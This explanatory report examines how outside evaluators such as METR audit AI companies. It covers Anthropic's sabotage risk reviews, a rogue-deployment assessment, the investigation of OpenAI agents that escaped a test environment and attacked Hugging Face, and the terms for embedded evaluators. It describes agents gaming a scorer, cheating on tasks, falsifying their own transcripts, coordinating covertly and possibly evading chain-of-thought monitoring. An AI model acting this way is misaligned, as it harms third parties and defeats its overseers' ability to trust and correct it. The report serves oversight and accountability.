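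Follow-up questions can also uncover confusion that a single answer would hide. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist for a review of the company's report on sabotage risk (METR, 2025). METR could not publish the answers, but it asked follow-up questions in writing and in interviews with employees. These helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood one another about training methods that might make chains of thought harder to monitor.

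## Outside reviews of how AI companies use their own models

METR asked Anthropic about its training methods in 2025 because it was reviewing a risk assessment that Anthropic had written. METR had written the GPT-5 assessment itself. It has since used both arrangements to study the risk that models used by AI companies' staff for coding and research might sabotage that work or escape control. Outside reviewers mainly judge an argument when the company writes the assessment. If they write it themselves, they can choose the questions and run tests, but they still have to ask the company about much of what happens inside it.

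### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, for example by planting flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models. The report judged this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". It was written as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. The judgment relied on three claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

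METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what a small METR team could read from 20 August. The team had the draft risk report with and without its proposed redactions, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic also allowed METR to talk to Apollo Research, an outside group that had tested an early version of Opus 4.

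METR had to rely on Anthropic for some facts. One was an estimate of effective compute, the computing that would be needed to reach a model's performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic used the estimate to rule out a dramatic leap in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. Anthropic explained its method, but METR could not directly verify the figures. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of its policy being broken in relation to sabotage.

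METR tried to corroborate Anthropic's answers to its assurance checklist. It asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal chat system. METR could also contact other employees privately. It had interviewed one person by the time it finished the review, and that person's account was not substantially inconsistent with the company's.

One employee interview is weak corroboration of a company's answers. If one employee in five knew something that contradicted those answers and would say so, a single interview with a randomly chosen employee would miss it 80% of the time, and ten would miss it about 11% of the time. More interviews would not reveal a mistake that everyone at the company shared.

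The follow-up questions that exposed confusion among Anthropic's staff about training and chains of thought were more useful. Anthropic first called the training pressure on the chain of thought negligible, but then found evidence that this may have been wrong and revised parts of its report.

METR would have had a weaker case for its main objection if it had accepted Anthropic's first answer instead of the corrected one. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could hardly conceal a dangerous motive without reasoning about it in text that monitors could read. METR replied that a model might leave such motives out of its text without planning to, especially if training had penalised it for mentioning them.

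METR had two other significant disagreements. It thought Opus 4 might behave better in Anthropic's tests because it could tell they were tests, and it thought Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version lists three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report or answered METR's points.

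METR still agreed that the risk was low, based partly on experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limited abilities, so its agreement did not depend entirely on Anthropic's argument. METR extended the conclusion to Opus 4.1 based on information that Anthropic redacted from the public version. METR supported the redactions, but readers had to trust METR's judgment that the redacted information was reassuring.

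### Private answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic sent METR its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on 11 February 2026. METR read the full text, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and a draft of another internal review. It also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows where the private answers changed METR's opinion, so readers can see some of the effects of relying on company statements.

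| What Anthropic told METR | How METR responded |
|---|---|
| Results of its scans for training tasks that reward power-seeking. One scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and staff had done a basic check of those by hand. | Reduced a significant issue to a minor one |
| The model generally reasoned in writing about its decision to cheat on a set of impossible tasks | Withdrew a minor issue |
| The model had scored low on a test of very rare misbehaviour. The report had said only that the test failed to bring out the model's full ability. | Withdrew a minor issue |
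| Why the model refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research than earlier models had | Withdrew a minor issue |
| Its experiments with SHADE-Arena, the test of secret side tasks, had flaws, and the model's true score was probably lower than reported | Worried slightly less about the score and slightly more about errors in other experiments |

METR does not report repeating Anthropic's work in any of these cases. The answers may all have been true, and METR had some reason to believe Anthropic because the company had volunteered the 4% failure and the flaws in SHADE-Arena. Such admissions make it less likely that a company is lying, but they also show that its published results can contain mistakes that outsiders would not notice.

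METR's remaining objections were mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tested for goals and behaviour that the company did not intend. METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. While measuring time horizons, METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although its methods for detecting cheating in the two models were not identical. METR therefore thought the assessment might have missed other misbehaviour, and it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from the tests.

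It also found little evidence of an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR examined more closely in its next review.

Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and METR removed two significant and six minor issues from a second version of its review. Seven of the eight were problems with the quality of the reasoning, which a company can often fix by rewriting the argument. METR's doubts about the alignment assessment remained.

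METR (2026) advised readers to use its review of the original version. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence came largely from outside Anthropic and did not exist when the company released the model.

### The survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also judged that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, including AI research. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests no longer revealed the limits of its ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the opinions of 16 staff about whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months.

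An employee survey is a form of inquiry, and METR received the results secondhand. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the survey questions, Anthropic's account of its follow-up conversations, an internal review, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring of the pace of its research. METR compared these materials with the published claims and found several reasons to discount the survey.

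The lowest option an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, just as it could have if they had all put the chance at 1%.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees read at the start that the survey was one of Anthropic's main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level. The key question was in a table of abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge how AI affected their work, because of its own experiments on programmers' productivity.

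Five employees first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they had meant, but METR does not describe a similar follow-up with the other eleven. If some of the eleven had misunderstood the question and understated the risk, the process would not have corrected them. Following up only on alarming answers can only reduce the number of such answers, even if nobody pressures the employees.

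Anthropic reported that, in the end, no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR wrote in its March review that five participants had changed their answers after the follow-up, but Anthropic later told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR then said it would be more accurate to report that fifteen participants had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered.

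One missing answer hardly changes what the survey shows about the risk. But METR had repeated the error in its own March review, which readers could have taken as outside confirmation. METR found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

METR wrote two versions of this review as well. In the second, it assumed that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements, so it removed one significant and one minor issue. Anyone could later check this assumption against the public text. METR (2026) promised another review if the final changes differed in ways that mattered.

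METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". With only that evidence, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model substantially automating any dangerous field of research.

### When the reasoning is good but nobody has checked the facts

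METR rated the main claims in all three Anthropic reports on analytical rigour, adequacy of information, and whether METR agreed with them. Analytical rigour meant whether the reasoning supported the claim. Adequacy of information meant whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly and whether it could easily clear up any doubts by sharing more. None of the ratings recorded whether METR had checked the facts, so a claim could get the best rating on all three even if it depended on an unverified company statement.

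The scan of training tasks shows how this can happen. A simplified version of the argument has three premises:

1. Anthropic scanned all the tasks used in training for rewards that encourage power-seeking.
2. The scan would have found most such rewards.
3. It found none that were worrying.

If these claims are true, training on those tasks probably did not encourage the model to seek power. A reviewer can see this without visiting the company. She can also find gaps in the reasoning, as METR did when it pointed out that misaligned goals might come from other stages of training. But she cannot tell from the argument whether the scan ran on every task, and METR knew about the 4% failure because Anthropic told it.

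Small doubts about facts add up when an argument depends on all of them. Suppose a reviewer finds no fault in the reasoning, but the argument depends on five facts and she is 95% confident of each. If the facts are independent, her confidence that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. She can be more confident than that in the conclusion if she has other grounds for it, as METR did in May.

A reviewer may also never see the part of the company where the problem is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, so it was open when Anthropic issued its February report. METR did not review that report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, but reading them might not have revealed the gap. A reviewer checking the reasoning would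 find no error in a sentence such as "our filters block requests for help with biological weapons." To find the gap, somebody had to compare the filters' records with the records of all the conversations.

Reading documents is better for finding inconsistencies between them, such as the difference between the survey answers and Anthropic's summary of those answers. It works best when the company's mistakes are honest and it answers follow-up questions carefully. A company that wanted to deceive METR could have supplied false compute estimates or a false account of its scans, and METR had few ways to find out.

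### How METR wrote the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assesses whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. METR chose the question and wrote the assessment, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026.

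According to METR, each company gave it access to the most capable model or models available internally, including their raw chains of thought. METR developed a questionnaire, and the companies supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

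Because METR assessed whole companies, it could cover powerful models that staff may use internally for months before release. An assessment timed to the release would come too late to cover that internal use. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. In particular, they could not have hidden a large deployment from an active company investigation or kept it running through a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

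METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the types of evidence behind this conclusion, which the table sorts by where they came from.

| Question | METR's tests and observations | Information from the companies | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenge tasks, including an attempt to hack METR's infrastructure | How staff used agents internally | How AI performs in real work |
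| Motive: might they attempt harm? | Cheating in METR's evaluations and challenge tasks | Incidents reported privately, training incentives, and the companies' own experiments on misbehaviour | Incidents in published safety reports |
| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed? | Scores on four benchmarks without written reasoning | Model architecture, monitoring arrangements, cases of misleading reasoning, and statements about training | General research on monitoring |

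*METR also gave weight to some absences of evidence. The division is approximate, because METR does not give a source for every item.*

METR's evidence about means depended least on what the companies told it, because METR could test the agents' abilities itself. It found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check, but were weaker at strategic judgement and at acting unnoticed. METR still relied on each company to identify its most capable internal model, and if a company had left out a stronger one, the results would have been too reassuring.

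On the question of agents' motives, METR had directly observed agents cheating on hard tasks. But it also reported that, outside artificial scenarios, it was not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. That finding depends heavily on what the companies noticed and chose to report, so METR would have reported the same thing if a company had missed or concealed such an incident.

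METR depended most on the companies for its evidence about opportunity. It thought monitoring the agents' reasoning was likely to work because the most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. This is a claim about the models' architecture. A typical language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it has to write out intermediate steps to work through a long problem. A model built to reason in a hidden internal form would not have this limitation, and monitors could miss much of its reasoning.

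METR partly corroborated the companies' claim by measuring how well models did without written reasoning. If a model had solved long problems just as well that way, METR would have had reason to doubt the claim. A poor score supports the claim only for the kinds of problem tested, and only if the model was trying.

The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. That statement could be true even if accidental training had made some chains of thought less reliable. In the weeks before publication, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that some of their graders had seen chains of thought by mistake.

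METR tested some safeguards directly as well, so its view of them did not rest only on the companies' descriptions.

### Silent exits and vetoes

The four companies could not veto the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both of its 2026 reviews described above, but never did. The only reported effect of this right on the wording was that METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6.

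A company's veto over publication makes a favourable review less informative even when the company doesn't use it. Suppose one review in five would be unfavourable and companies block half of those. About 11% of published reviews would then be unfavourable instead of 20%, and readers would think too well of the industry even if every published review was honest. The risk was smaller in Anthropic's case because METR was free to tell people that it was reviewing the reports, so if Anthropic had blocked a review, outsiders could have noticed that it was missing.

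The pilot with four companies lacked that protection. Each participant could leave at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not disclose that it had left. Readers therefore can't tell whether any other company joined and then withdrew. If a company with poor safeguards had withdrawn, the report could be accurate about the other four and still mislead readers about the industry. The right to leave may also have given companies some leverage over what METR wrote, though METR does not report that any of them threatened to use it.

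Participants could also redact or anonymise their information. METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. Some "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from the redactions it had marked, but readers could not check this.

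METR acknowledged that it needs good relationships with the companies to do its work, and that this influenced both the silent exit option and how rarely it objected to redactions. It also acknowledged that in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Those are ordinary editorial reasons to omit a claim, but METR was judging relevance while hoping to work with the same companies again. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies, so a customer or regulator could not learn from the report which one had the worst monitoring.

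METR stood by its conclusions but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. The pilot gave the public an assessment that no company could block, while the Anthropic reviews gave more detail about a named company. In those reviews, readers can match METR's objections to particular sentences and see which objections Anthropic's revisions resolved.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

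Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. According to The Next Web, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low in that report. METR reviewed two sections, one on that risk and one on automated research, under very different conditions.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions. The reviewers had agreed to do the work before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

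METR reviewed the section on automated research using a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR had objected that Anthropic was looking for full automation and could miss a large acceleration of research before that point. The additional access allowed METR to study the acceleration itself.

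METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range about 1.3 to 3 times). With less certainty, it attributed most of the increase to AI systems doing AI research.

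Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a reasonable concern in a study of how to speed up AI research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms were better for readers than those of the spring pilot, when METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant.

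Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR said that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant. Other experts might have reached a different estimate from the same data, but they cannot see it. thezvi notes that the redactions also covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. METR reported no clear bottleneck, but readers have to take its word for that, and METR itself has often had to rely on what Anthropic told it.

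## The Hugging Face investigation and evaluators inside companies

METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly dealt with harm that AI models might do, but in the summer of 2026 it investigated harm that models had already done. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

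A past event leaves records that investigators can inspect, but in this case OpenAI held most of them, so the investigators depended on the company to hand over the right ones.

### Who chose the records

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research would assess how its models had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood did the work at OpenAI's offices, on terms described in their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

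OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as how the agents had reasoned and whether they had hidden their actions. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes and whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions with its raw chain of thought. It added about 200 more when the team asked for broader data. It also provided the contents of an improvised message board where the agents had exchanged information without permission. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which is a sensible way to find an attack but can't show how much of it the transcripts leave out.

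The investigators could use the message board to check how much of the relevant activity the transcripts covered, because it listed agents' activity whether or not OpenAI had selected their transcripts. The team drew 100 messages at random and searched for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team matched only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

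METR had already proposed a fuller set of data on 3 August. OpenAI replied that this would take substantial extra time, and METR was willing to publish with a warning about the gaps. After the 30% result, OpenAI collected 1,196 transcripts using a simple search for agents that had used the board. The team drew another 100 messages and this time traced 99 to an agent in its transcripts. If those agents had written only 95% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would contain at least 99 of theirs about 4% of the time.

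On their third visit, the investigators discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, either by showing a different command from the one they had run or by showing a false result. They found clear examples in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. An earlier scan for deception had missed this. All the examples were small, obvious tests, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler ones.

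### What the investigators took from OpenAI

The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, mainly about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put the data together. It also relied on OpenAI for several facts that it could not check or did not check carefully:

- OpenAI attested that nobody had redacted the transcripts. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction.
- OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents had sent through the same software. This was consistent with what the investigators saw, but they did not examine it closely.
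- OpenAI said it had chosen 26 June as the start date because an agent first gained administrator access to that software then. Whether it was really the first time was out of scope.
- OpenAI said that its own researchers could no longer use the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. METR could not use it either.

The investigators could not use re-performance because they lacked access to the main model. They could read what the agents had done, but they could not give the same model a different task or prompt to see whether it still attacked.

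The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. This model was made by OpenAI, the company under investigation, and had powered the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case, it described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the agent had acted deceptively. The investigators checked samples by hand but could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

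The incident itself raised other doubts. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board the next day. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in a way that mattered, but could not rule it out. They also never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

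One date had confirmation from outside OpenAI. OpenAI said the last meaningful attack took place on 13 July. Hugging Face, which had no reason to protect OpenAI, reported cutting off the agents' access that day, and the transcripts matched that date.

### What each report added

The investigators gave a different account of why the agents attacked. The Decoder had reported in July that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a hacking test called ExploitGym, and Fortune (2026) also described them as looking for answers. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that agents had inferred Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks.

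But METR and Redwood found from the agents' messages and chains of thought that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers. The agents wrongly expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained an answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the search for specific solutions among their other reasons, so the earlier accounts had some basis but were incomplete. A company that believed the agents only wanted answers might hide the answers better but leave the scorer and the logs exposed.

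Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, credits METR and Redwood with finding that about 1,200 agents on the board sent 70,000 messages and that 700 agents joined the attack. She notes that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt the company had given the agents and the sample messages its staff had shown at a conference. METR and Redwood quoted many messages and passages of reasoning, although OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from chains of thought.

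OpenAI's report contains facts that the investigators had no mandate to establish. Agents had been leaving notes for one another since May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July, but it says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

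These admissions are embarrassing, which makes them more credible. But METR and Redwood had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their remit. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. The public still relies mainly on OpenAI's own account of why people there let the test continue.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they had noted it. They acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

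### Why auditors need to talk to ordinary staff

The nine conversations at OpenAI were useful partly because the researchers knew the data first-hand. If OpenAI had let METR speak only to an authorised spokesperson, that person would have asked the researchers which transcripts they had supplied, perhaps had a lawyer check the answer, and passed it on. The spokesperson could honestly have said, "We have given you the transcripts relevant to the intrusion," and METR might not have learned that somebody had picked them by searching for particular signs.

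A second spokesperson would probably have consulted the same people. Interviews corroborate a claim when the people the auditor speaks to know the facts independently. If an engineer who ran a test and one who monitored it give different accounts, she knows which logs to ask for. METR's interviews helped expose the confusion among Anthropic's staff in 2025 in this way.

Interviews have weaknesses too. Employees forget things, repeat rumours and sometimes bear grudges, and an engineer may know only a small part of a large system.

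Companies have good reasons to control what their staff disclose. An engineer might reveal a valuable training method without realising it, or describe an unfixed security flaw. METR works with several competing developers, so each has to trust it not to share their methods with the others. Companies also have duties to customers, and sharing a lawyer's advice with outsiders can weaken their right to keep it confidential in court. An employee can also be wrong, and readers might mistake his opinion for the company's position.

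Most of these risks arise when information spreads beyond the auditor. A company can reduce them by binding her to confidentiality and checking her report for secrets before publication, while still letting her question staff in private. The most sensitive secrets may need tighter limits. Requiring staff to clear every answer with a manager goes much further, because the auditor would then hear the manager's version. In October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report.

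### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed three researchers. It said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). The *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond this. The reports did not identify the information or the organisation (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*).

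Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

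Balesni gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. In a letter published on 8 October, the three said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang warned that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

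OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and that it generally keeps employment matters private. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* (Financial Express) reproduces the full statement.

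Neither account has much public corroboration. OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, and the researchers have their own reputations to defend. Both accounts could be partly right, because an employee can break a rule on confidential information while doing assigned work. An independent investigator would need to read OpenAI's policy and the messages in question. METR could supply copies of any messages it received.

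Whichever account is correct, the dismissals may have made other staff less willing to talk to evaluators. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what they may safely say. In the earlier example, where one employee in five would reveal a contradiction, ten random interviews would miss it about 11% of the time. If half of the employees who would have revealed it stayed silent out of fear, that figure would rise to about 35%.

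Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and in November it signed agreements with four organisations, including METR.

### Contracts for embedded evaluators

Before those agreements, Anthropic publicly pledged in September to let embedded evaluators examine its work. These are outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would do the same. According to the Reuters report in NDTV, the two companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

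Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI signed with four AI research organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo published details of its terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares these terms with those of the Hugging Face investigation.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
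|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Three people for six days, using data that OpenAI supplied | Six people with company laptops, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, records and monitoring systems |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Discussions with researchers, but restrictions on publishing what they say |
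| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

The detail about Anthropic's encouragement to staff comes from *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a UA.News summary of a TechCrunch article. If employees act on that encouragement, METR can compare accounts from many people without waiting for the company to arrange interviews.

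METR's access has at least one important limit. NDTV reports that it excludes model architecture. If so, METR will still have to take partly on trust the claim that models cannot reason at length without writing, which was important to its spring assessment. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the limit as covering redactions of "certain model architecture details". On that reading, METR might be able to check the claim but not publish the evidence.

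Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier.

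METR works unpaid, but Anthropic will directly pay the consulting firm Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's role also seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent and should not, for example, hold shares in the developer or receive funding from it.

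Apollo will examine four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for working covertly against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo is due to receive relevant training data and records of changes made during training, including some of the evidence METR lacked when it asked about GPT-5's training in 2025. But thezvi argues that the new agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI offers assessors only "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

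Apollo also agreed not to publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule has a sensible purpose. Like written representations in financial auditing, it turns casual remarks into statements for which the company is accountable. If an engineer tells Apollo that no grader saw a model's chains of thought, OpenAI has to decide whether to stand behind the statement, and may check the training records first.

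However, the rule makes it easier to publish reassuring remarks than damaging ones. If the engineer says instead that a grader did see the chains of thought, OpenAI has a reason not to attest to it. Apollo would then have to find the training logs or tell readers only that OpenAI had declined to attest. Readers should take such a refusal seriously, as in the release-review example. Apollo can also use what the engineer says to decide which logs to request, but only if the engineer feels safe enough to make the remark.

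## From company statements to direct evidence: the first two AI Assurance Levels

The contracts for embedded evaluators differ so much that a reader learns very little from the statement "outside experts assessed our models." In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a common scale for such assessments, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level of an audit shows how confident the auditor is in her conclusion and how much she had to assume to reach it. At the lowest level, she mostly assumes that what the company tells her is true.

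### The four levels

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Main methods | Estimated cost | Stated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks | Black-box access to several versions of a model, chains of thought, a few internal documents, written representations | The auditor's own tests, document review, interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
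| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Gray-box access, samples of logs, records of computing use, decisions and past incidents | Re-running internal tests, comparing practice with policy, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access and authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
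| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Full access, including to computing hardware and sites | Checks designed to catch active deception | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

*Each level adds to the access of the one below it. The authors call the costs loose estimates and give a single figure for AAL-3 and AAL-4. The readiness dates are from January 2026, and the last two depend on large investments starting soon.*

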